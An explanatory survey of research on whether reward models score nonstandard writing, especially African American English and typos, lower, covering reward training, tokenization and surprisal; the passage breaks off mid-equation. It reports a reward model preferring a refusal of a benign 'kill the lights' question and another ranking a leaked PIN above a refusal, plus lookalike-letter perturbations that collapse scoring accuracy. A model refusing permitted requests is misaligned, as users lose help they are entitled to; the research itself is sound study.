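# Reward Model Penalties for Nonstandard Writing: Tokenization, Pretraining Frequency and Annotator Preference

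## What are reward models, tokens and nonstandard writing?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward, which is meant to be higher for responses people would prefer. AI developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. As a result, the language model tends to produce less of whatever the reward model scores low. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers and to grade finished systems.

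Nonstandard writing is text that departs in spelling or grammar from the standard taught in schools. It includes typing errors, texting abbreviations and the written forms of dialects such as African American English (AAE), a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. To test whether a reward model penalizes such writing, researchers use it to score two versions of a text with the same meaning, one standard and one nonstandard. The reward gap is the standard version's score minus the nonstandard version's, so a positive gap means a penalty. A response-side gap compares two versions of the response, while a prompt-side gap compares two versions of the user's prompt with the same response.

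### From language model to reward model

A reward model is built from a language model. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) define a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the sentence. In one of their examples, "There are" is more probable than the misspelling "Their are". So a language model can distinguish standard from nonstandard text before anyone has labelled a preference.

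*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as two parts. A large network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden representation, and an output layer turns that list into a probability for every unit in the model's vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a scalar head, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. The head usually works on the representation at the end of the response, where the network has processed the whole prompt and answer. The language model that supplies the network is called the base model. It has normally been pretrained on a very large body of text, and often given some training on instructions as well.

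Training on preference data then adjusts the head and the network together. Each example is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled by a person or a model. For an early and influential reward model, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The data was more than 96% English. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels were quite noisy.

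The standard way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function applied to the score difference. Training minimizes the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen response scores much higher and large when the rejected response scores higher. If a reward model gives the standard version of an answer 3.1 and a respelled version 1.9, the reward gap is 1.2. Since 1 / (1 + e^−1.2) is about 0.77, the model predicts that people would choose the standard version 77% of the time. A gap of zero would mean 50%, and a gap of 2.4 about 92%. The loss on this pair is 0.26 if the labellers chose the standard version and 1.46 if they chose the respelled one. In the second case, the next training step moves the two scores closer together.

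The method has changed little. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) adds a linear head to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open 72-billion-parameter model, and trains it with the Bradley–Terry objective in a single pass over human preference pairs. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one pass is usual because more passes tend to cause overfitting.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. This allowed OpenAI to shift its scores so that the contractors' own demonstration answers averaged zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions also imply identical preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Since both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, the loss doesn't determine whether a prompt in AAE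 should score higher or lower overall than its standard counterpart. The loss is designed to compare responses to the same prompt, so a raw score gap between prompts may be little more than an arbitrary offset.

To test nonstandard writing in prompts, it is safer to check whether a reward model still scores the better of two responses higher. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rejected Dialects*, with both prompts and responses rewritten into AAE, and found that 17 reward models ranked the pairs correctly less often, by an average of four percentage points.

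### The log-ratio reward

A language model can also serve as a reward model without any scalar head. When developers train a language model against a reward, they usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues began from the known solution to that problem. The best model under the penalty gives each response its reference probability, multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one, where β sets how strict the penalty is. Solving for the reward gives

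r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the trained model, π₀ the reference model and Z the rescaling factor. Z depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the log-ratio: how much more probable the response has become since preference training began. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this log-ratio into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model on the labelled pairs directly. Any model trained in this way doubles as a reward model. With β at 0.1, a standard response whose log-ratio is 12 higher than that of its respelled twin has a reward gap of 1.2, and the same 77% follows.

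Because the log-ratio reward divides by the reference model's probability, a rare spelling lowers the reward only if preference training has changed the answer's probability. If a respelled answer is exactly as improbable after preference training as before, its log-ratio is zero. Razin and colleagues nevertheless found that log-ratio reward models depend more on surface features than the other kind. They trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same data, and the log-ratio kind performed worse on paraphrased or translated responses. They explain that raising the log-ratio reward of one response can leave unchanged, or even lower, the reward of a response with the same meaning in different words. Respelling is a similar kind of change, although their comparison used paraphrase and translation.

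Developers can also fit a reward model to numerical ratings by regression (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025, *reWordBench*). The gap between two scores is then in rating points and does not convert into a preference probability. Generative reward models answer in words, and the score is the probability of a reply such as "Yes". An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade or compare responses, with no separate reward training.

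### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

Before any of these models processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, comes from data compression, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text. The method starts with single characters and a mark for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats both steps for a set number of merges.

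In their toy example, the training words are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Two merges produce "lo" and then "low", and two more produce a word-final "r" and then a word-final "er". The word "lower", which is not in the training text, is then split into two tokens, "low" and "er". With enough merges, a frequent word becomes a single token, while a rare one stays in pieces. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compared seven tokenizers, all of which use byte-pair encoding, with vocabularies from about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 to about 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3.

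A small change in spelling can undo a merge. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gives the example of "building", which may be one token, and "buildin'", which may be three: "build", "in" and the apostrophe. The usual measure of this splitting is fertility, the number of tokens divided by the number of words. Fertility is at its minimum of 1 when the vocabulary contains every word in the text. Gubler measured 1.3 for English web text with OpenAI's gpt-oss tokenizer. Elle compared tweets in AAE with standard rewrites and found that AAE had higher fertility with every tokenizer tested, by an average of 0.07 tokens per word.

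That is only seven extra tokens in a hundred words, but fertility is an average, and *Beyond Fertility* (2025) warns that an average can hide heavy splitting of particular words. The seven tokens could come from seven words that each gained one, or from two words that were each split into several pieces. Fertility is also a poor way to compare languages, because scripts differ in what counts as a word. Gubler recommends comparing fertility only within one language.

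Surprisal measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a language model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the text, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with probability one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and a token with probability one in a hundred has 4.6. The surprisal of a word is the sum over its tokens, and the surprisal of a text is the sum over its words. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. If a text of four tokens has a total surprisal of 8 nats, the average is 2 and the perplexity is e², or about 7.4. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) interprets perplexity as the number of real choices the model has for the next token, so a perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction.

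Total surprisal therefore equals the number of tokens times the logarithm of the perplexity. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* uses this identity to compare models with different tokenizers. Because the total depends on the number of tokens, a respelling that splits a word into more tokens can change the total and the per-token average by quite different amounts.

### Kinds of nonstandard writing

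| Kind | Nonstandard | Standard | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Dolphin anw shark | Dolphin and shark | Spelling |
| Phonetic respelling | buildin' | building | Spelling |
| Texting form | c u tmrw | see you tomorrow | Spelling |
| Dialect grammar | What my partner iPhone PIN? | What is my partner's iPhone PIN? | Grammar |
| Romanized text | aap kaise hain | आप कैसे हैं (Hindi: "how are you?") | Script and spelling |

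Typos are accidents, which Wu and colleagues imitated by replacing a letter in 30% of words. One version used a neighbouring letter on the keyboard, giving "pcean" for "ocean" and "syarks" for "sharks". Most of these strings are rare in any kind of writing. Phonetic respellings and texting forms are deliberate and follow conventions, and some are common online. Phonetic respellings also record a pronunciation, so a reader may learn something about the writer from them. Informal romanization, which is writing a language in Latin letters when it normally uses another script, has conventions but no fixed spelling. For example, one Hindi writer types "kaise" and another "kese".

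Unlike the other kinds of nonstandard writing, the dialect grammar example keeps the standard spelling of every word. It differs from standard English only in lacking "is" and the possessive "'s". If a reward model gives a sentence like this a lower score, the reason cannot be that the tokenizer split unusual spellings. The sentence may even take fewer tokens than its standard version. When Elle compared standard English with rule-based versions of five other varieties, the Indian and Singaporean English versions typically took fewer tokens than the standard text.

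Experiments often mix the two sorts of change. Mire and colleagues made their AAE test set by applying ten grammar rules and then respelling words to match AAE pronunciation, so a gap in reward scores on the finished text could come from either step. AAE-speaking students rated the respelling method 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so a low reward score might be due to the text's artificiality. Real tweets avoid that problem, but they can combine dialect grammar, respelling and texting forms in a single line.

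Comparing the rewards for two versions of a text also assumes that they mean the same thing. Elle checked this with a text-embedding model, which represents texts as points, with similar meanings close together. Tweets in AAE and their standard rewrites had a similarity score of 0.92, where 1 is identical, while unrelated texts scored 0.41. The rule-based versions scored above 0.98.

A score gap between two texts with the same meaning is not always an error. Wu and colleagues hold that an ideal reward model gives such texts similar scores, but they concede that a change of form can make a response worse in style, which would justify a lower score. For example, a user who asks for a cover letter does not want typos in it. A gap is much harder to justify for a prompt-side effect, where the response is the same and only the user's way of writing differs.

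### Three candidate causes

The penalty may come from the tokenizer, if it splits unusual spellings into pieces that the model handles less well than whole words. It may also come from pretraining, if the base model was trained on few examples of such writing and the reward model inherits the weakness. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models inherit other biases from their base models even when the preference data is identical. Or the penalty may come from the preference data, if the people or models that label it prefer standard writing. Mire and colleagues connect this possibility with annotators who do not represent the range of users.

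These causes can act together and are hard to separate. Byte-pair encoding merges frequent sequences, so a spelling that is rare in the tokenizer's training text is likely to be both split and unfamiliar to the model. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) warn against simply comparing words inside a vocabulary with words outside it, because the two groups already differ systematically. Similarly, if annotators dislike respelled words, low rewards will accompany high token counts even where the tokenizer does no harm. Elle followed English dialects from tokenization to finished models and concluded that the disadvantage builds up at every stage.

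## Do reward models score nonstandard writing lower, and by how much?

Reward models give clearly lower scores to responses that a program has rewritten into African American English (AAE). When people wrote the AAE themselves, some reward models score it lower and others score it higher. Both findings come from Mire and colleagues, whose experiments are the main evidence on whether reward models score nonstandard responses lower. Other researchers have tested AAE prompts and text full of typing errors, but they measured different quantities, so their numbers can't be compared directly with those from Mire and colleagues.

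### Seventeen reward models on rule-made AAE

Mire and colleagues built their test from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark in which each item consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. People decided which response was better for some items, while for others the chosen response comes from a stronger language model than the rejected one. The researchers removed items containing program code, because respelling a keyword can break a program, which left 1,843 of the 2,985 items. They then applied ten grammar rules and ten respelling rules to every prompt and response. Three AAE speakers had earlier checked the grammar rules on more than 2,500 sentence pairs and found each rule at least 91.4% accurate.

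The 17 reward models had between about 2 billion and 20 billion parameters. Twelve had a scalar head and five used the log-ratio reward. On the standard text, they scored the chosen response above the rejected one in 70% to 89% of items. All 17 did worse on the AAE version, by one to seven percentage points and by four on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Mire and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of AAE in preference data explains part of it.

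Some of the resulting errors are serious. When the prompt asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal above the reply "1234". In the AAE version, the same model scored "1234" higher. When a user asked how to "kill the lights" in a room, another model scored practical instructions above a refusal that treated the question as a harmful request. When the responses were in AAE, it scored the refusal higher.

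Errors like these could arise because reward models understand AAE less well or because they simply penalize nonstandard responses. A simple penalty could produce them because the rules change long responses more than short ones. In four of the eight reversals that Mire and colleagues print, the rejected response is so short that the rules left it unchanged or nearly so, while they made several changes to the chosen response. Two of these rejected responses are the numbers "1234" and "22.5", and the other two are one-line refusals. If a reward model lowers the score slightly for every odd spelling, the chosen response can fall below the rejected one even when the model has understood both. Eight hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens, but they make the accuracy loss hard to interpret.

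The reward gap is a more direct measure. Reward models score on very different scales, so Mire and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's d, the average gap divided by a standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The standard version scored higher on average with all 17 models, and d ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. If the gaps follow a bell curve and the divisor is their own standard deviation, the standard version scores higher in about 67% of pairs at a d of 0.44 and about 85% at 1.03.

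An effect size measures how consistent a score gap is, not how strong a preference for the standard version the gap implies. For instance, a reward model that always scored the standard version almost exactly 0.1 higher would have a very large d, but under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 corresponds to only a 52% chance that people choose the standard version. The effect sizes therefore can't be converted into preference probabilities without the raw gaps.

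### Standard replies to AAE prompts

Mire and colleagues tested AAE prompts separately from standard ones, because a standard English reply may seem reasonable for a standard prompt but is less obviously right for an AAE prompt. They kept the prompt fixed and compared the scores of the AAE and standard replies, which makes this their cleanest measurement of how a reply's dialect affects its score. With AAE prompts, all 17 models scored the standard reply higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. With standard prompts, effect sizes ranged from 0.39 to 0.96.

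Changing the prompt to AAE reduced the effect for 13 of the 17 models, but the average fell only from 0.62 to 0.57. AAE replies still scored lower on average after an AAE prompt, which suggests that reward models don't mainly reward a reply for matching the user's way of writing. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer AAE in standard English.

Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE less favourably than one that used standard English, including on trustworthiness. A penalty on AAE replies therefore does not always go against what AAE speakers want. But the reward models' penalty in this test did not reflect such a preference, because it was nearly the same whether the user wrote in AAE or standard English.

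### AAE that people wrote

The pattern does not hold for human-written text. Mire and colleagues assembled 2,365 pairs, of which 2,019 are AAE tweets with standard rewrites and 346 come from online sources and transcribed speech. On these pairs, nine reward models scored the AAE version significantly higher, six scored the standard version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

| Comparison | Range of d | Average d | Models scoring standard text higher |
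|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-made AAE, main comparison | 0.44 to 1.03 | 0.68 | 17 of 17 |
| Rule-made AAE replies, standard prompt | 0.39 to 0.96 | 0.62 | 17 of 17 |
| Rule-made AAE replies, AAE prompt | 0.34 to 0.85 | 0.57 | 17 of 17 |
| Human-written pairs, no prompt | −0.65 to 0.34 | −0.07 | 6 of 17 |

Positive values of d mean a penalty on AAE, and the averages are unweighted means over the 17 models.

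Mire and colleagues also tested whether the rewards for the same texts correlated with how closely each text resembled AAE. They estimated the resemblance with a classifier built from geolocated tweets and census data. Nine models gave lower rewards to more AAE-like texts and eight gave higher ones, with correlations between −0.32 and 0.38. The researchers think this partly reconciles the results on these texts with the RewardBench result. But the split is nearly even, and a correlation across different texts also reflects differences in subject matter.

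One likely reason for the contrast is that the rule-made text is odd. AAE-speaking students rated the respelling rules 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and the printed examples do look unnatural. In an explanation of identity theft, "lines of credit" becomes "lans of credit" and "types of financial crimes" becomes "tops of financial crimes". Elsewhere, "euthanize" becomes "ufenize", and "ways" becomes "waz" in one response and "wase" in another. Few people write like this, and some respellings, such as "tops", are different words. A reward model that scores these responses lower may be penalizing garbled text more than AAE.

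The classifier's scores support this explanation. The tweets had an average AAE score of 0.39, and their standard rewrites had 0.19. For the RewardBench responses, the rules raised the score only from 0.06 to 0.10. The RewardBench pairs therefore differed less in AAE score but showed a much larger penalty. The comparison is rough, since a classifier built on tweets may work poorly on long, formal answers.

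The two tests also differ in which version is the original. In RewardBench, the AAE text was converted from standard English. In the tweet test, a person wrote the AAE text and someone else translated it into standard English. Translation often makes text somewhat awkward. If reward models score awkward text lower, that would widen the gap in the first test and narrow it in the second.

Mire and colleagues emphasize that tweets differ from the text reward models normally score. Tweets aren't responses to requests, so the researchers had to supply an empty prompt, and they acknowledge that its effect on the scores is unclear. Informal writing is also much more common in tweets than in assistants' answers, so a reward model could penalize AAE only in answers. In that case, the RewardBench penalty would be real but limited to one kind of text.

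The type of reward model may matter too. The three strongest preferences for AAE in the human-written pairs, from −0.44 to −0.65, all come from log-ratio models. Log-ratio models also have four of the five smallest penalties in the main RewardBench comparison. Dividing by the reference model's probability may cancel part of the drop in probability that rare spellings cause. But five log-ratio models with different training data are too few to establish this, and one of them, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, had the largest penalty of all 17 models on the human-written pairs.

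Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three language models to rate the same 2,019 tweets and their rewrites on traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. Although the results above are mixed, these models rated the AAE versions higher on negative traits and the standard versions higher on positive ones. The differences grew when a model saw both versions together.

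Kondapally and colleagues tested general language models on questions about stereotypes, which is a different task from scoring a response. The effect of seeing both versions is still relevant to how developers collect preferences, because a scalar-head reward model scores each response separately, while an LLM judge often sees two at once. If the effect carries over to judgments of quality, separate scores could understate the penalty an LLM judge would apply in a direct comparison.

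### When only the prompt changes

Elle kept the response identical and varied the prompt. The test used 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard English and AAE. Ten reward models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, scored the correct answer to each problem twice, once after each version.

Eight of the ten models had a prompt-side gap significantly different from zero. Five of them scored the answer higher after the standard problem, by up to 0.48, and three scored it higher after the AAE problem, by up to 0.22. Two reward models from the research institute Ai2 had gaps in opposite directions, although they started from versions of the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The gap was 0.41 for the one that started from the pretrained version and −0.19 for the one that started from the instruction-trained version.

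The sign of the gap also changed with the subject of the problem. Across all ten models, the average gap was 0.43 for algorithm problems, −0.08 for logic, −0.14 for planning and a nonsignificant 0.04 for mathematics. Elle describes the effects as small, with d no greater than 0.25, but that limit applies to results pooled across models, where the models' gaps partly cancel. One model's own effect size is 0.42 (its t-statistic divided by the square root of 1,200). So an individual reward model can have a moderately consistent prompt-side gap even though reward models as a group have no common one.

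These results are compatible with a penalty on AAE answers, because Elle's test uses the same answer both times and so can't detect one. The training loss also doesn't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt, so a gap whose sign varies by model and topic is roughly what one would expect.

Suppose a reward model gives two answers scores of 3 and 1 after a standard prompt, and 2.5 and 0.5 after the AAE version of that prompt. The prompt-side gap is 0.5 for both answers. The first answer still scores 2 points higher than the second after either prompt, so the model predicts the same preference. The gap would not affect training that compares answers to the same prompt, but it would matter if a developer applied a single cutoff score to conversations from all users, since more of the AAE conversations would fall below it.

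Conversely, a reward model might give the correct answer the same score after both prompts but rank a wrong answer above it more often when the prompt is in AAE. Scoring only correct answers would not detect this. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test could detect it in principle, but they changed prompts and responses together, so the effect of the prompt can't be separated from that of the response.

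### Typing errors

Typing errors are a useful comparison because they change spelling without adding dialect grammar. Wu and colleagues introduced them into RewardBench, leaving out mathematics and code, and tested ten of its leading reward models from late 2024, seven that gave scores directly and three that were generative. They put the errors in the prompt and both responses. In three versions of the test, they altered one letter in 30% of words.

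| Change to 30% of words | Average change in accuracy | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter replaced by a keyboard neighbour | −5 points | −17 points | +6 points |
| Extra letter inserted | −5 points | −18 points | +5 points |
| Letter deleted | −3 points | −11 points | +5 points |

The average losses are close to the four points that Mire and colleagues found for AAE, but the models vary a great deal. The three largest losses all came from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which started at 83% accuracy. The only three gains came from QRM-Llama3.1-8B, which started at 75%. QRM's accuracy also rose when Wu and colleagues appended a random Twitter handle to each text, from 71% to 80% on a somewhat different set of items, so its improvement with typos probably doesn't reflect a preference for misspelling.

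Paraphrasing in standard English can lower a reward model's accuracy more than typos do. One 8-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 91% to 87% with keyboard errors and to 75% when a language model had paraphrased the prompt and responses. Some of that drop may be legitimate, since a paraphrase can improve a bad answer or spoil a good one. Rewriting itself could also account for part of the four-point loss that Mire and colleagues found for AAE, because they did not include a control that rewrote the text to a similar extent in standard English.

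The most damaging spelling change came from Wu and colleagues, who replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "e". One model's accuracy fell from 90% to 51%, about the level of guessing. Human dislike of how the text looks cannot explain that loss, because the text looks the same to a person.

These figures measure ranking accuracy, not the gap in reward. Both responses contain errors, so an equal penalty on each would leave accuracy unchanged. Wu and colleagues chose rankings partly for this reason. They also found that some changes with little effect on accuracy drastically altered the raw scores, so a small loss of accuracy could accompany a large penalty.

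*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more sensitive measure than accuracy, the probability that the reward model assigns to people preferring the chosen response. If typos shrink the difference between two scores from 2 to 0.2, the ranking stays correct and accuracy does not change, but the probability falls from 88% to 55%. The method tests whether the average fall is statistically significant and whether its effect size exceeds a user-set limit. Like accuracy, this measure would miss a penalty that lowers both responses' scores equally.

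Some scoring systems tolerate far more misspelling. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested an automated scorer for short written answers about workplace and study situations. OpenAI's GPT-5 series models pick out features of each answer, and a regression fitted to human ratings converts those features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan randomly replaced, deleted or inserted characters in 545 student answers, at rates from 5% to 50%.

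| Character error rate | Average score | Cohen's d against the original |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 3.11 | n/a |
| 10% | 3.21 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 3.08 | −0.02 |
| 30% | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 35% | 2.80 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| 50% | 1.70 | −1.28 |

Here a negative d means the misspelled answers scored lower. At an error rate of 30%, "indicate" became "indicape" and "robust to" became "rnobstOo", yet the average score dropped by only 0.13. Wu and colleagues tested much lighter errors. They altered one letter in 30% of words, which is roughly 6% of characters at about five letters a word.

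The scorer tolerates errors partly because Walsh and Ivan built it to disregard spelling and grammar, since the test measures skills such as collaboration. They studied a single system and work for the company that runs the test. The scorer is also more like an LLM judge with specific instructions than a reward model trained on general preferences. The result does show that a system based on language models can read badly misspelled text without marking it down. It is weaker evidence about dialect, because random errors carry none of the social associations that Kondapally and colleagues found with AAE.

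### Size, direction and conditions

It is well established that reward models score assistant-style answers lower when rules have converted them into AAE, but the size of the gap for natural AAE is much less certain. The average d of 0.68 is probably too high, because the respelling rules produce strange text that would lower scores in any dialect. The average of −0.07 for tweets is not a good substitute, since tweets are not answers to prompts. A fair estimate needs answers that AAE speakers have written to real prompts, and Mire and colleagues call for such a dataset.

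The evidence also covers a narrow range of writing and models. The measurements that vary whole responses concern only AAE and come from reward models of at most 20 billion parameters released before 2025. Elle included newer and larger models, but its whole-text test varied only the prompt, and it showed no general penalty. When the responses were isolated tokens, those found only in dialect text scored higher on average than those found only in standard text. For typos, the published figures give accuracy losses, usually of a few points, but not the average reward gap.

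## How does splitting a spelling into more tokens change a model's estimate of it?

If the tokenizer causes the penalty, splitting a spelling into more tokens must change how a model handles it. The simplest place to look is the probability a language model gives the spelling, since reward models start out as language models. If "building" is one token and "buildin'" is three, the model gives "building" a single probability, while the probability of "buildin'" is that of "build" times that of "in" after "build" times that of the apostrophe after both.

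The table below follows both spellings through a model at the same point in a sentence. The token probabilities are invented.

| | building | buildin' |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 3 |
| Token probabilities (invented) | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Probability of the whole spelling | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Total surprisal | 3.9 nats | 6.9 nats |
| Surprisal per token | 3.9 nats | 2.3 nats |
| Perplexity | 50 | 10 |
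| Surprisal per character | 0.49 nats | 0.86 nats |

The model gives "buildin'" a probability 20 times lower than "building", so its total surprisal is higher. Its perplexity is nonetheless five times lower, because perplexity is based on the average surprisal per token. Two of the three tokens in "buildin'" are easy to guess after "build", so they add to the total but lower the average. A researcher who compared perplexities would wrongly conclude that this model predicts the respelling better than the standard form.

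Real measurements can mislead in the same way. Elle divided the per-token perplexity of altered English texts by that of the originals and took the median across language models. The ratio was 0.73 for text in alternating capitals, lIkE tHiS, and 0.24 for a translation into Khmer. Language models are surely not better at Khmer than at English. The Khmer ratio is more likely low because tokenizers cut Khmer into very small pieces, many of which are very easy to predict from the piece before.

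### Which measure to use

Total surprisal is the better measure for comparing two spellings of the same text because it depends on the probability of the whole string, while an average per token also depends on how many tokens the tokenizer makes. Surprisal per character is a useful second measure when the spellings differ in length. If "tomorrow" and "tmrw" both had a total surprisal of 8 nats, the model would assign them equal probability, but the texting form would have 2 nats per character and the standard form 1. "Building" and "buildin'" both have eight characters (counting the apostrophe), so both measures rank them the same way.

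Both measures depend on the tokenizer, however. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, make this point about surprisal per byte, which is closely related to surprisal per character and is often described by researchers as independent of the tokenizer. They consider an untrained model that gives every token the same probability. Its surprisal per byte still varies with the tokenizer, and on English web text it is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

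They compare tokenizers, but the same arithmetic applies to spellings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the untrained model gives "building" a surprisal of 10.8 nats and "buildin'" 32.5, only because "building" is one token and "buildin'" is three. Total surprisal therefore measures how improbable a spelling is under a given model, but not how much of that improbability comes from the splitting and how much from the spelling's rarity.

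Schaeffer and Koyejo also divide the surprisal of a correct answer into the surprisal of giving one of the available answers, of choosing the right one, and of writing it in a particular way. They prove that if a scoring rule gives its best expected score only to the true probabilities of exact strings, the score must depend on the last of these. An unusual spelling therefore lowers an answer's log-probability even if the model is just as certain of the answer's content.

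### How much extra splitting is there?

Splitting doesn't change a model's estimate of AAE much. Elle found an average gap of 0.07 tokens per word in tweets, which comes to about 14 extra tokens in a 200-word answer. *Beyond Fertility* likewise reports nearly the same fertility for formal and informal English.

In the rule-based versions that Elle tested, Appalachian English, AAE and Chicano English typically took more tokens than the standard text, but Indian and Singaporean English did not. The order of the dialects by token count was the same for all seven tokenizers, from GPT-2's to GPT-5's. These counts are for whole texts, so a dialect that leaves out small words can take fewer tokens even if it has some unusual spellings.

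| Rule-based version | Tokens, compared with standard text | Per-token perplexity, divided by that of standard text |
|---|---|---|
| Singaporean English | Fewer | 4.92 |
| Indian English | Fewer | 3.99 |
| AAE | More | 3.13 |
| Appalachian English | More | 2.10 |
| Chicano English | More | 1.46 |

The two versions with the fewest tokens have the highest perplexity ratios. Having fewer tokens explains a small part of this, because the same total surprisal divided by fewer tokens gives a higher average. Suppose the standard text averaged 3 nats per token, and the Singaporean version had the same total in 10% fewer tokens. The average would rise to 3.33 nats and the perplexity ratio would be 1.4, far below 4.92. So these versions are much harder to predict for some reason other than extra splitting. Their vocabulary and grammar may be rare in training text, or the conversion rules may produce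 sentences that nobody would write.

Indian and Singaporean English are therefore good test cases. If reward models penalized dialects only because of token counts, they should not penalize these two. The response-side measurements so far cover only AAE, so this prediction is untested.

The gaps between languages are far larger. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites two influential results from 2023. Petrov and colleagues found that token counts for the same content differed between languages by a factor of 2 to 15, and Ahia and colleagues found that the price of processing equivalent text in commercial systems varied about tenfold. Figures from *The African Language Tax* (2026) and Gubler show that these differences persist with newer tokenizers.

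| Language | Tokenizer | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5's | 1.22 |
| French | gpt-oss | 1.5 |
| German | gpt-oss | 1.7 |
| Median African language | GPT-5's | 2.29 |
| Czech and Polish | Several | 2.2 to 3.7 |
| Hindi | GPT-2 | 7.5 |
| N'Ko (West Africa) | GPT-5's | 10.87 |

Some of this reflects the languages themselves. Zulu, for example, builds long words from many parts, which partly explains its high number of tokens per word. Even so, the gap between English and N'Ko is more than a hundred times the gap between standard English and AAE tweets. An effect of splitting that is clear across languages could therefore be too small to notice between dialects.

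Heavy splitting isn't always a sign that a form is rare. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes an English–Nepali tokenizer that used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. Increasing the share of Nepali in its training text twice did not change this number. The cause was a rule, inherited from GPT-2, that cuts text into runs of letters before any merging begins. Nepali vowel signs do not count as letters in the Unicode standard, so the rule broke words at every vowel sign, and the tokenizer could not merge the pieces however much Nepali it was trained on.

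An apostrophe isn't a letter either, so under the same rule "buildin'" can never become a single token, however often people write it, though "buildin" could. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite case of "teh", a typo for "the" that is common enough online to get its own token if the tokenizer is trained on web text. Exceptions like these, where a frequent spelling is split or a nonstandard one is kept whole, are useful for separating the effect of splitting from that of rarity.

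### What splitting does on its own

Splitting a spelling into more tokens doesn't necessarily lower its probability. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, the probability of "he" times the probability of "llo" after "he" would equal the true probability of "hello", and so would the probability from a tokenizer with a single token for "hello". Lesci and colleagues prove the general result that, in a perfect model, adding a token to the vocabulary has no effect on the probability of its characters. In the example above, a perfect model would give "buildin'" 3 nats more surprisal than "building" only if people wrote it 20 times less often in that context.

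Real models are imperfect, and the size of the effect in them is hard to measure. Comparing words in the tokenizer's vocabulary with words outside it is misleading, because the words in it are more frequent and would have higher probabilities however they were split. Giving a trained model the same word split two ways isn't a fair comparison either, because the model saw only one of the splits in training.

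Lesci and colleagues avoid this problem with a regression discontinuity, a method from economics and education research. It is classically used to compare students just above and just below an exam cutoff, who are nearly identical except that only one group receives a prize. Byte-pair encoding has a similar cutoff because it stops adding tokens when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the candidate ranked 31,990 gets its own token and the one ranked 32,010 stays split into several tokens, although the two are about equally common.

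To see which candidates had just missed the cutoff, the researchers built a tokenizer with 320,000 tokens and cut its ranked list short at 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000. They trained language models from scratch with the shortened vocabularies and recorded the average log-probability that each model gave to the characters of every candidate near the cutoff. Then they fitted the equation

average log-probability = a + b × rank + ψ × W

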